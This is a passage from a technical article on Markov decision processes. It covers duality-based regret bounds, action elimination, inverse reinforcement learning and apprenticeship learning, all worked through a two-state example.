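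In the example with its original reward, v* = (3,6) has slack 1/2 for staying in state 1, 9/2 for moving in state 2, and zero for the other two state-action pairs. An optimal policy that starts in state 1 must therefore move immediately and then stay in state 2 forever.

The two programs also combine into a single expression, which Cevher uses to introduce methods for larger problems:

(1−γ)μ0·v + d·(r − Mᵀv), to be minimised over v and maximised over d ≥ 0.

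If v violates the inequality for some pair, increasing that entry of d makes the expression arbitrarily large. Collecting the terms in v gives r·d + v·((1−γ)μ0 − Md), so if d violates a flow equation, some choice of v makes the expression arbitrarily low. The constraints on each variable therefore come from optimizing over the other. An optimal v and d form a saddle point, where changing v alone cannot lower the expression and changing d alone cannot raise it. An algorithm can search for a saddle point by adjusting v and d together.

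### Regret as a sum of one-step losses

At v = v*, the bound (1−γ)μ0·v* is the highest possible return, so the duality gap of a policy with occupancy measure d is its regret:

regret = Σ d(s,a) ℓ(s,a), where ℓ(s,a) = v*(s) − r(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v*(s′).

The number ℓ(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for optimal actions and positive for all others. Reinforcement learning researchers usually work with its negative, called the advantage. In *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026) point out that the advantage coincides with the slack in the linear program.

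The regrets in the earlier table follow from the two nonzero losses, 1/2 for staying in state 1 and 9/2 for moving in state 2. The coin-tossing policy spends a third of its discounted time staying in state 1, so its regret is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. "Always move" spends a third of its discounted time moving in state 2, so its regret is 1/3 × 9/2 = 3/2. The policy that stays once before moving spends half of its discounted time staying in state 1, so its regret is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

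The one-step losses add up to the full regret, even though a bad action can lead to a bad state and do lasting damage. The loss ℓ already includes that damage, because v*(s′) is lower for worse next states. A further mistake in the bad state adds its own loss, and d measures how often that mistake happens.

The identity also limits how often a policy with low regret can make a given mistake. No term in the sum is negative, so a policy with regret at most ε spends at most ε/ℓ(s,a) of its discounted time on the pair (s,a). In the example, a policy with regret at most 0.1 spends at most 1/5 of its discounted time staying in state 1 and at most 1/45 moving in state 2.

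### Proving upper and lower limits on regret

Computing the regret exactly requires v*, which means solving the problem. Without it, the two programs still give separate proofs, one for each direction.

A value bound v proves that a policy's regret is at most the duality gap, because the highest possible return is at most (1−γ)μ0·v. A rival occupancy d′, a point of Φ with a higher return, proves that the regret is at least r·d′ − r·d, because the highest possible return is at least r·d′. For "always stay", which has a return of 1, several proofs of each kind are available:

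| Proof | What it establishes about the regret of "always stay" |
|---|---|
| Rival: toss a fair coin in state 1, stay in state 2 (return 4/3) | at least 1/3 |
| Rival: move once, then stay (return 3/2) | at least 1/2 |
| Value bound v = (6,6) (return at most 3) | at most 2 |
| Value bound v = (4,6) (return at most 2) | at most 1 |
| Value bound v = (3,6) (return at most 3/2) | at most 1/2 |

The second and last rows together prove that the regret is exactly 1/2. By strong duality, such a pair of proofs exists for every suboptimal policy. An optimal policy has no rival, and v* alone proves that its regret is zero.

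A positive gap doesn't prove that a policy is suboptimal. The gap between v = (4,6) and the policy that moves once and then stays is 2 − 3/2 = 1/2, and that policy is optimal. In general,

gap = [(1−γ)μ0·v − highest possible return] + regret.

The term in brackets measures how loose v is, and it's the same for every policy. At v = (4,6) it equals 1/2, so the gap of 1 for "always stay" is half looseness and half regret. The gap alone doesn't show this split. Someone who has only a value bound and a positive gap can say that the policy might be suboptimal, by at most the gap.

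Subtracting two gaps computed from the same v cancels the looseness. "Always stay" has a gap of 1 and its rival a gap of 1/2, so their returns differ by 1/2. But this is the rival proof again, and it works only if we already have the second policy.

A search that tries thousands of policies and finds none better is also inconclusive, because it might miss a better policy that requires changes in several states at once. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a policy's return stays at 0 if its action changes in any single state, but becomes positive if its actions change in two states. A value bound covers all the untried policies because it limits the return at every point of Φ.

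### Repairing a value function

A vector v from a rough calculation, a learned model or a guess will usually violate some Bellman inequalities, and it proves nothing until those violations are removed. Each column of M sums to 1−γ, so adding a constant k to every entry of v raises the left side of every inequality in Mᵀv ≥ r by (1−γ)k. Let e be the largest violation, which is the maximum of r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s) over all pairs (s,a). Adding e/(1−γ) to every entry of v then removes all violations.

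Starting from v = 0, the largest violation is the largest reward, 3. Adding 3/(1/2) = 6 to each entry gives (6,6), which proves that the highest possible normalised return is at most 3. This bound is obvious, since no reward exceeds 3, but a better starting v gives a tighter one.

On the normalised scale the repair raises the bound by exactly e, because the factor 1−γ cancels. This makes the repair useful for linear programming solvers that work with rounded numbers, which may return a v that violates some inequalities by a billionth. Adding the correction makes that v a valid proof and raises the bound on the return by only a billionth. The same formula can also tighten a loose bound. At v = (10,10), every inequality in the example has slack of at least 2, so e is −2. The formula then subtracts 4 from each entry to give (6,6).

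A useful starting point is the value function vπ of the policy π being examined, which gives the discounted sum of rewards that π collects from each state. The return of π is (1−γ)μ0·vπ, so the gap after the repair is e. The regret of π is therefore at most the largest gain, in any state, from changing its action once and then following π again. "Always stay" has vπ = (2,6). In the first round of policy iteration, the only gain was 1, from moving out of state 1, so the policy's regret is at most 1.

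The same vector measures what a rival gains. Putting vπ into the identity (Mᵀv)·d′ = (1−γ)μ0·v and rearranging gives, for any occupancy measure d′,

r·d′ − r·d = Σ d′(s,a) [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) vπ(s′) − vπ(s)].

Researchers call this formula the performance difference lemma. The term in brackets is the one-step gain, and it is weighted by the rival policy's visits, not the original policy's. The policy that moves once and then stays spends half of its discounted time on the move out of state 1, which has a gain of 1, so its return is 1/2 higher than that of "always stay". Evaluating "always stay" once and looking one step ahead therefore shows that its regret is between 1/2 and 1.

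Policy iteration stops when no change of action would improve the policy. At that point vπ satisfies every Bellman inequality, which proves that the policy is optimal. The simplex method for the occupancy program works the same way, but usually changes the action in one state at a time. Grand-Clément therefore describes policy iteration as a "block simplex" algorithm. Both methods end with a policy and a matching value bound, so proving optimality takes no extra computation.

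### Discarding actions before solving the problem

In the 1960s, bounds on the optimal values had a more practical use, which was to save computing time. MacQueen (1967) published a test, in *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems*, that uses upper and lower bounds on the optimal values to eliminate actions permanently. Suppose the vectors L and U satisfy L ≤ v* ≤ U. If

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) U(s′) < L(s),

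then even with the most optimistic continuation, action a earns less than state s is certainly worth. It can't attain the maximum in Bellman's equation, and no later calculation needs to consider it.

The repair above supplies U. A downward version supplies L. Apply Bellman's update once, and let e_min and e_max be the smallest and largest entries of Tv − v. Then

v + e_min/(1−γ) ≤ v* ≤ v + e_max/(1−γ),

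where the constant applies to every state. To prove the lower bound, call the left side u. Adding a constant k to v adds γk to Tv, so Tu = Tv + γe_min/(1−γ). This is at least v + e_min + γe_min/(1−γ), which equals u. So Tu ≥ u, and applying T repeatedly gives a sequence that never decreases and converges to v*.

Value iteration, the simplest method of dynamic programming, applies T again and again, so these bounds need almost no extra work. In the two-state example, starting from zero, they develop as follows:

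| v | Tv | L | U | Actions the test discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (6, 6) | none |
| (1, 3) | (3/2, 9/2) | (2, 4) | (4, 6) | moving in state 2 |
| (3/2, 9/2) | (9/4, 21/4) | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | staying in state 1 |

In the second round, moving in state 2 earns at most 0 + 4/2 = 2, while state 2 is worth at least 4. In the third round, both entries of the value vector change by the same amount, so the two bounds coincide. Staying in state 1 earns 1 + 3/2 = 5/2, while state 1 is worth 3. This leaves one action per state, so the problem is solved, although value iteration has only reached (9/4, 21/4).

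MacQueen took his bounds from a working paper from two years earlier, *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems*. He tried the test on an example from Howard's 1960 book, in which a car owner regularly decides whether to keep the present car or trade it for one of a different age. The example suits the test because most of the possible trades are clearly bad, and evaluating them in every round wastes time.

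Grinold (1973), in *Elimination of Suboptimal Actions in Markov Decision Problems*, pointed out that linear programming and policy iteration also make the bounds easy to compute. The value function vπ of any policy is a lower bound on v*, and its repaired version is an upper bound. For "always stay" these bounds are (2,6) and (4,8). They rule out moving in state 2, because moving there earns at most 2 and always staying earns 6. Hastings and Mello (1973), in *Tests for Suboptimal Actions in Discounted Markov Programming*, proposed another test and compared it with those of MacQueen and Porteus. By 1981, van Nunen had built a test like MacQueen's into a modified form of policy iteration, which evaluates each policy approximately with a limited number of updates. Ohno (1981), in *A Unified Approach to Algorithms with a Suboptimality Test*, treated such algorithms for problems in which the time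 between decisions can vary.

The test refers to policies that are optimal from every starting state. A policy that is optimal from the given start can still include a discarded action at a state it never reaches.

#### Error bounds from a single number

Many analyses use a coarser bound that depends only on the Bellman residual, the largest absolute value among the entries of Tv − v. If the residual is ρ, every entry of v is within ρ/(1−γ) of the corresponding entry of v*. Grand-Clément uses this bound as a stopping rule for value iteration. In the two-state example, the rule needs a residual of at most 0.005 to guarantee that v is within 0.01 of v*. This takes eleven rounds, whereas the two-sided bounds determine v* in the third. The residual bound is weaker because it ignores the direction of the error. In the third round, every entry of v is too low by exactly 3/2, but the residual bound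 shows only that each is off by at most 3/2 in either direction.

A bound on the distance between v and v* must also be converted into a bound on a policy's loss. Singh and Yee showed in 1994 that if every entry of v is within ε of the corresponding entry of v*, a policy that chooses the best actions by one-step lookahead on v loses at most 2γε/(1−γ) from any starting state. On the normalised scale, this is a regret of at most 2γε. Grand-Clément includes the same bound. It can be very loose. At v = (1,3), the error is 3, so the bound on the regret is 3, twice the highest possible return.

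The two-sided bounds also give a tighter bound on regret. By the same argument as for L, the chosen policy π has a value of at least Tv + γe_min/(1−γ) from each state, and v* is at most Tv + γe_max/(1−γ). The regret of π on the normalised scale is therefore at most γ(e_max − e_min). At v = (1,3) the two changes are 1/2 and 3/2, so the regret is at most 1/2. This bound can't be improved, because staying and moving tie in state 1 at this v, and breaking the tie in favour of staying gives the policy "always stay", which has a regret of exactly 1/2.

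#### Action elimination in an exact algorithm

Graur and colleagues build an exact solution method around a test that uses a single error bound. If every entry of v is within ε of v*, replacing v with v* changes the slack of a Bellman inequality by at most (1+γ)ε, with up to ε from v(s) and up to γε from the average over next states. So if the slack at v exceeds (1+γ)ε, the slack at v* is positive, and no policy that is optimal from every state uses the corresponding action in s.

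Their algorithm picks a policy, evaluates it exactly, computes approximate optimal values and discards every action that fails the test. If the policy's value falls short of v* by η in some state, at least one of its actions must have a one-step loss of at least (1−γ)η, since smaller losses at every step would add up to less than η. The test is certain to discard that action if ε is below η(1−γ)/(2(1+γ)). So each round either removes an action or shows that the policy is optimal. To reach the required accuracy without knowing η, the algorithm replaces the rewards with the policy's one-step gains, which are on the same scale as the remaining possible improvement.

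In the worst case, this deterministic version may discard only one action per round, so the number of rounds can grow with the number of state-action pairs. Picking the policy uniformly at random removes more actions per round in expectation, so the expected number of rounds grows only with the number of states, up to logarithmic factors. This means far fewer rounds when each state has many actions.

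### What a checker must know and do

One can check a value bound without knowing how it was found. Checking the Bellman inequalities requires the rewards r, the transition probabilities P and the discount factor γ. The start distribution μ0 is needed only at the end, to compute (1−γ)μ0·v. Checking a rival occupancy requires P, γ and μ0 for the flow constraints, and r to compute its return. Checking a statement about regret also requires the return of the policy in question. If P is wrong, the conclusion may be false for the real system even when the arithmetic is correct.

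Either check uses each transition probability once, so it takes about |S|²|A| multiplications. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that's 10 million, or 100,000 if each action in a given state can lead to only ten next states. If the rival is given as a policy without its occupancy measure, the checker must first solve a system of |S| linear equations, which normally takes more computation but is routine at this size.

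Checking a value bound takes about as much computation as one round of value iteration, so it is faster than computing an approximate solution by a factor of roughly the number of rounds. Grand-Clément's formula implies that, for rewards between 0 and 1, value iteration needs at most about 460 rounds to get within 1% of the largest possible value when γ = 0.99, and about 4,600 when γ = 0.999. Cevher recommends dynamic programming for short horizons and linear programming for long ones, because the running time of linear programming solvers need not grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

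Solving the problem exactly takes more computation than checking a solution. An algorithm that Ye published in 2005 has a running time that grows with the fourth power of the number of state-action pairs, or 10¹⁶ for the problem with 10,000 pairs. The best of the bounds that Graur and colleagues list for long horizons is about 4 × 10¹⁰, a few thousand times the computation needed for a check. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors and describe worst cases, so they only indicate orders of magnitude. Still, checking has only a modest advantage in a problem of this size, because anyone with enough computing power to check every inequality can probably solve the problem as well. The proofs are more valuable when the solution comes from software that the checker doesn't trust, or from a heuristic with no guarantee.

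The Bellman inequalities don't contain μ0, so a value bound stays valid if the process starts somewhere else. In the example, v = (3,6) shows that the highest normalised return from state 2 is at most 3. A rival occupancy would have to be recomputed for the new start. If the reward changes instead, the rival remains a point of Φ and only the two returns need recalculating. The value bound must be checked against every inequality again, and it may fail at any pair whose reward has gone up.

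## Which rewards make an observed policy optimal, 2000 to 2008

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the rewards that make a known policy optimal. The outsider watching the bakery had the same problem, and inferred that cake earned between one and three times as much as bread. Ng and Russell derived the corresponding inequalities for an MDP in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

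### Inequalities for a fully known policy

Ng and Russell used rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. Let π be the observed policy and vπ its value function, and suppose the observer knows what π does in every state. As in policy iteration, π is optimal from every state exactly when no change of a single action looks better one step ahead. R(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels from the comparison, which leaves

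Σ P(s′|s,π(s)) vπ(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a) vπ(s′) for every state s and action a.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from Bellman's equation in the same way. The values depend linearly on the reward, since vπ = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R, where Pπ has a row for each current state. For a given policy, the condition is therefore a set of |S|(|A|−1) linear inequalities in the unknown rewards R(s).

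Suppose an observer of the two-state example knows that the decision maker moves in state 1 and stays in state 2. Then v(2) = 2R(2) and v(1) = R(1) + R(2). In both states the chosen action leads to state 2 and the other action leads to state 1, so both inequalities reduce to v(2) ≥ v(1), or R(2) ≥ R(1). The observer learns that the reward in state 2 is at least as high as in state 1, but doesn't learn the size of the difference.

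The zero reward satisfies all the inequalities for every policy, as Ng and Russell noticed. To pick a more informative reward, they looked for one that makes deviations from π expensive. Define the margin of π in state s as the left side of the inequality minus the right side for the best alternative action. Their linear program maximises

Σₛ margin(s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|, subject to the inequalities above and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax.

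According to lecture notes from Brown University (2024), the bound Rmax stops the reward from growing without limit, and the penalty favours sparse rewards, which are non-zero in only a few states. The bound is needed because doubling the reward doubles every margin. The user chooses the penalty's weight, λ.

In the example with Rmax = 1, both margins equal R(2) − R(1). The program returns R = (−1, 1), the most extreme reward within the bound, when λ is below 2, and the zero reward again when λ is above 2. The observed behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the user's choice of λ.

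With infinitely many states, it is impossible to write down all the inequalities. Ng and Russell's version for this case samples some of them and restricts the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features. It penalises violations instead of forbidding them, because there may be no reward of that form that makes π exactly optimal. They also give an algorithm that works from observed trajectories instead of a known policy. Brown University's notes describe that algorithm as not very practical but an important first step.

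### The same question by duality

An observer who watches the process only from its usual start sees the occupancy measure d, but not what the policy would do in states it never reaches. By strong duality, d is optimal under r exactly when some v satisfies

Mᵀv ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v = r·d.

Here d is known, r and v are unknown, and the conditions are linear in r and v together. A linear program can therefore search all the rewards that fit, using |S||A| inequalities, one equation and one extra unknown per state. Comparing d with every vertex of Φ would give the same set of rewards, but the number of vertices can grow exponentially with the number of states.

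The two-state example is small enough for the direct comparison. "Always stay" has the occupancy measure A, and Φ has only two other vertices, so A is optimal when its return is at least as high as those of B and C:

r(1,stay) ≥ ½ r(1,move) + ½ r(2,stay),

r(1,stay) ≥ ⅔ r(1,move) + ⅓ r(2,move).

If the reward is (1, 0, x, 0), the second inequality always holds and the first becomes x ≤ 2. At x = 3/2, for example, A is optimal because v = (2,3) satisfies all four Bellman inequalities and v(1)/2 = 1 is the return of A.

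These conditions are weaker than Ng and Russell's. When rewards depend only on the state, both inequalities reduce to R(1) ≥ R(2). Ng and Russell's inequalities for the policy that stays in both states also require R(2) ≥ R(1), since staying in state 2 must be optimal too, so R(1) = R(2). Someone who starts in state 1 and always stays never shows what they would do in state 2, so an observer who knows only A doesn't have that information.

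### The normal cone

The rewards that make d optimal form the set

N(d;Φ) = { r : r·d ≥ r·d′ for every d′ in Φ },

which mathematicians call the normal cone of Φ at d. It is a cone because any positive multiple of a reward in the set is also in the set. One can think of r as an arrow. The optimal points of Φ are the ones farthest along the arrow's direction, and the normal cone at d contains all arrows for which d is among the farthest points.

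Only the part of the arrow that lies in the plane of triangle ABC affects which policy is best. For the midpoint of an edge to be optimal, that part must be perpendicular to the edge, or one end of the edge would be better. A corner is optimal for a range of directions, and the range is wider for a sharper corner. The angle at A, the corner for "always stay", is about 29°, so its range is 180° − 29° = 151°. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred at zero, "always stay" is therefore optimal with probability 151/360, or about 42%. Seeing an optimal decision maker always stay rules out the other directions, about 58% of the total.

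No reward direction in the plane makes a point inside the triangle optimal. An optimal decision maker who uses every action in every state must be indifferent between all policies.

The dual conditions also give a formula for the cone. Let ℓ = Mᵀv − r. The zero gap means that ℓ·d = 0, so the rewards in the cone are exactly those of the form

r = Mᵀv − ℓ, with ℓ ≥ 0 and ℓ(s,a) = 0 wherever d(s,a) > 0.

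One can construct a reward that fits the behaviour by choosing any v and then subtracting any penalties for state-action pairs the decision maker never uses.

### Why the reward remains ambiguous

Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but multiplies every regret by the same number.

Constant rewards, including zero, make every policy optimal. They are in the normal cone at every point of Φ, so no demonstration can rule them out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call them trivial solutions that most likely contain no information about the expert's task.

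Potential shaping is harder to spot. It adds Mᵀφ to the reward, where φ is any vector with one number per state. This changes the reward of the pair (s,a) by

φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) φ(s′).

Shaping adds φ(s) to the reward in each state and subtracts the discounted φ of the next state. Over the whole process, these terms cancel except for the first φ. The return of every policy therefore changes by the same constant, (Mᵀφ)·d = (1−γ)μ0·φ, and all regrets stay the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit Ng and colleagues with showing in 1999 that shaping preserves the set of optimal policies. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where φ is c/(1−γ) in every state.

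In the two-state example, let φ = −v* = (−3,−6). Shaping turns the reward (1, 0, 3, 0) into (−1/2, 0, 0, −9/2), the negatives of the one-step losses. The original reward is positive for staying in state 2, while the shaped reward is negative for mistakes and zero otherwise, but every policy has the same regret under both.

The two rewards can have different optimal policies if the environment changes, because M contains the transition probabilities. If the way out of state 1 is blocked, an attempt to move leaves the decision maker there. Under the original reward, the best policy is now to stay in state 1, with a return of 1. Under the shaped reward, staying gives a reward of -1/2 and trying to move gives 0, so the best policy is to keep trying to move. That policy has a return of 0 under the original reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a recovered reward is guaranteed to transfer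 to new transition laws and constraints only if it matches the true reward up to an added constant.

The cone contains rewards that differ by more than scaling and shaping. A reward in the example consists of four numbers, and shaping can change two of them freely. The remaining two can be taken as the regrets of B and C, which can be any nonnegative numbers if A is optimal. Under one reward that fits, B might lose 0.01 and C might lose 10, and under another the losses might be reversed. Shaping can't turn one reward into the other, and C is the more serious mistake under the first while B is under the second.

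This last ambiguity arises because an optimal decision maker never takes an inferior action, so the observer can't tell how much worse it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study decision makers who also get a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation). They take every action with positive probability, and better actions more often. The observer can infer the size of the losses from these frequencies, so the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. Demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can then determine it up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that identification up to potential shaping generally fails with other bonuses, or if the decision maker must satisfy safety constraints.

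### Choosing a scale for regret

Regret scales with the reward, so any reward can meet a bound such as "the regret is at most 0.1" if we divide it by a large enough number. Comparing regrets under different rewards therefore requires a normalisation, a rule that fixes the scale. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be nonnegative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. This excludes the zero reward, but not the constant reward 1/(|S||A|). It also makes the average reward 0.0001 when there are 10,000 pairs, so a regret of 0.001 is ten times the average.

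Their rule doesn't fix the scale completely. Dividing (1, 0, 3, 0) by 4 gives a reward that satisfies it, under which "always stay" has a regret of 1/8. Adding 1 to every entry and then dividing by 8 gives (1/4, 1/8, 1/2, 1/8), which also satisfies the rule and ranks all policies the same way, but the regret of "always stay" is now 1/16.

One could instead rescale the reward so that the best policy has a return of 1 and the worst a return of 0. "Always stay" then has a regret of 1/3, and no scaling or shaping of the original reward changes that. But rewards normalised this way don't form a convex set, so a linear program can't search them directly. The rescaling also doesn't work for constant rewards, because the best and worst returns are equal.

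### Matching the expert's features

Someone who wants only to do as well as an expert doesn't have to choose a reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, r = w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ, where the features are between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. For given weights, a policy's return then depends only on the k numbers fᵢ·d, its feature expectations. If these are within a Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most ε under any permitted weights. If the true reward differs from the weighted sum by at most η at every state-action pair, the returns differ by at most ε + 2η.

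Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. Once the largest margin is at most ε, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The apprentice draws one policy from this mixture at the start and follows it throughout. This guarantee holds even if none of the weights, which are guesses at the expert's reward, are correct.

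On the normalised scale, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to (k/ε²) log(k/ε). Observing (2k/ε²) ln(2k/δ) demonstrations is enough to succeed with probability 1−δ. For k = 64 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 100,000 demonstrations.

The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of a positive reward, and 30% of actions failed and caused a random move. After a few demonstrations the algorithm came close to the expert's return, while methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed many more or never reached that level. The comparison somewhat favors the algorithm because it used the best of the policies the algorithm produced, and picking that policy requires knowing the true reward or inspecting the candidates.

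In a highway simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection. The algorithm reproduced every style, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in that demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy. For the careful style, the averages were 0.0000 and 0.0001.

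### Improving on the expert

Matching features also copies the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, published in 2007, pointed out that the apprentice does almost as well as the expert but also almost as badly. They assumed that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, which means that the designer knows which features are good. They then looked for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert, whose occupancy measure is d_E:

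g = max over d in Φ of the min over w of Σ wᵢ (fᵢ·d − fᵢ·d_E).

This is a zero-sum game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights. The apprentice can always copy the expert, so g is never negative. If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. When they do this for every feature, g is zero and the apprentice can only match the expert.

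Suppose the features in the two-state example are the shares of time spent staying in state 1 and staying in state 2, and the expert always moves. The expert's feature expectations are (0, 0), and an apprentice who matches them must also always move. The coin-tossing policy has feature expectations (1/3, 1/3), so it beats this expert by 1/3 whatever the weights are. No other policy guarantees more, so g = 1/3.

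The minimax theorem for zero-sum games allows the max and the min to be swapped. For fixed weights, the maximum over policies is the expert's regret under those weights, so g is also the expert's smallest regret over all permitted rewards. It is zero if some permitted reward makes the expert optimal, and positive otherwise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly formulate inverse reinforcement learning as finding a reward that minimises the expert's suboptimality.

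In the example, the minimising weights are 1/3 and 2/3, which give the reward (1/3, 0, 2/3, 0). The value bound v = (2/3, 4/3) proves that no policy has a return above 1/3 under this reward, so no policy can guarantee a larger advantage.

Degenerate rewards are a problem here too. If the permitted set contains a constant reward, every expert is optimal under that reward, so g is zero. This happens in Abbeel and Ng's grid, where the features of the 64 regions sum to 1 in every cell, so equal weights give a constant reward.

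Syed and Schapire solve the game in rounds. In each round, they compute an optimal policy for the current weights, then shift weight towards the features on which this policy does worst relative to the expert. The apprentice picks one of the resulting policies at random. With enough rounds and demonstrations, its return is at least the expert's plus g − ε. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. For 64 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and with no other sources of error, the bounds are about 17,000 rounds and 14,000 demonstrations. Syed and Schapire believe that the smaller number of demonstrations would also be enough for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

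Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with feature matching in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The feature-matching apprentice also had 1.1, while Syed and Schapire's had 0.5 at the same speed. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Feature matching reproduced these figures exactly, but Syed and Schapire's apprentice drove at medium speed and had no collisions or off-road events. Their algorithm matched that apprentice's results without any expert, so the improvement over the bad expert probably came from the designer's knowledge of which features are good, not from the demonstrations.

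### Apprenticeship learning as one linear program

Abbeel and Ng had suggested in 2004 that Manne's linear program over visiting frequencies might give another method for apprenticeship learning. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, worked this out for the game:

maximise B, subject to B ≤ fᵢ·d − fᵢ·d_E for every feature i, Md = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0.

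B is a lower bound on the apprentice's advantage in every feature, and therefore on any weighted average of those advantages. The maximum of B is g. The division formula turns the optimal d into a stationary policy, so the apprentice no longer has to draw a policy at random. If every estimate of the expert's feature expectations is within ε of its true value, the apprentice's return is at least the expert's plus g − 2ε.

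Syed and colleagues measured how long the program took to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's return in grids like Abbeel and Ng's. The table compares its average times over ten trials with those of the fastest of three versions of the 2007 algorithm.

| Grid | Features | Linear program | Fastest version of the 2007 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 1.55 s | 10.27 s |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 8.62 s | 35.33 s |
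| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 11.14 s | 1,128.32 s |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 588.60 s | 1,469.56 s |

The linear program was about 100 times faster than the older algorithm with 2,304 features, but only 2.5 times faster in the largest grid, which had 64 features. The older algorithm has to evaluate each new policy on every feature, while each feature adds only one inequality to the linear program. Syed and colleagues suggest that the extra inequalities may even make the program easier to solve.

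The experts in these grids were optimal. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues used three experts that were each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. They averaged the returns over 10,000 random choices of the true weights. On the normalised scale, the results were:

| Expert | Expert's return | Linear program | 2007 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 0.825 | 0.884 | 0.983 |
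| Avoids collisions | 0.632 | 0.726 | 0.876 |
| Stays on the road | 0.749 | 0.812 | 0.974 |

Both methods have essentially the same guarantee, but it is weak here. Each expert is optimal under the permitted reward that puts all the weight on its best feature, so g is zero. Any policy that is no worse than the expert on every feature then solves the linear program, which may return such a policy even when another is much better on two features. Syed and colleagues describe this as a failure to break ties well and recommend the 2007 algorithm when the expert may be far from optimal.

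## How much a policy can lose when the reward lies in a set, 2003 to 2026

Syed and Schapire's apprentice could always copy the expert. Without an expert, the decision maker has only the set R of candidate rewards, and must choose a policy before learning which reward in R is true. Suppose R is a bounded polytope {r : Gr ≤ h}, where the matrix G and vector h are known.

In the two-state example, suppose the reward θ for staying in state 2 can be anything from 0 to 5, so the possible reward vectors are (1, 0, θ, 0). The return is 1 for "always stay" (vertex A of Φ), θ/2 for "move once, then stay" (B), and 0 for "always move" (C). A is therefore optimal when θ is at most 2, and B is optimal when θ is at least 2.

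### Maximin return

A cautious decision maker can choose the policy whose lowest return over R is as high as possible:

max over d in Φ of the min over r in R of r·d.

This number is the maximin return. In the example, every occupancy measure d has its lowest return at θ = 0, where the return is d(1,stay). That entry is largest at A, so the maximin policy is "always stay", which guarantees a return of 1.

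In 2003, *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, by McMahan, Gordon and Blum, applied this rule to a robot that crosses a mapped room while an opponent's hidden sensors watch parts of it. The opponent picks one of finitely many sensor placements, each with its own vector of costs, so the robot minimises its highest expected cost across the placements. In one version, built for games of laser tag, the opponent had a single sensor that could stand in one of four places and face one of eight directions. The best plan was a random mixture of several paths.

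With a finite list of candidate rewards r₁, …, rₖ, the problem is a linear program:

maximise z subject to z ≤ rᵢ·d for every i, Md = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0.

Syed and colleagues' apprenticeship program has the same form. One could apply it to a polytope R by listing its vertices, because a linear function over a polytope reaches its minimum at a vertex. But if each of 50 rewards lies in its own interval, R has 2⁵⁰ vertices, about 10¹⁵.

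Duality makes the list unnecessary. For a fixed d, finding the lowest return is itself a linear program, which minimises r·d subject to Gr ≤ h. Take a multiplier for each inequality and collect them in a vector y ≥ 0 with Gᵀy = −d. Then every r in R satisfies

r·d = −(Gᵀy)·r = −y·(Gr) ≥ −h·y.

So −h·y is a lower limit on the return of d under every candidate, and by strong duality the best y makes it exact. Choosing d and y together gives one linear program for the maximin return:

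maximise −h·y subject to Gᵀy + d = 0, y ≥ 0, Md = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0.

It has only one extra unknown for each inequality that describes R. Grand-Clément points out that the same step works when R has finitely many convex constraints and strong duality holds, but the result is then a convex program instead of a linear one.

The dual of this program proves that no policy can guarantee more. It minimises (1−γ)μ0·v subject to Mᵀv ≥ r and Gr ≤ h. This is the value program with the reward r as an extra unknown. For any feasible pair (r, v), every policy earns at most (1−γ)μ0·v under that r. In the example, θ = 0 and v = (2,1) give an upper bound of 1, which matches the guarantee of "always stay".

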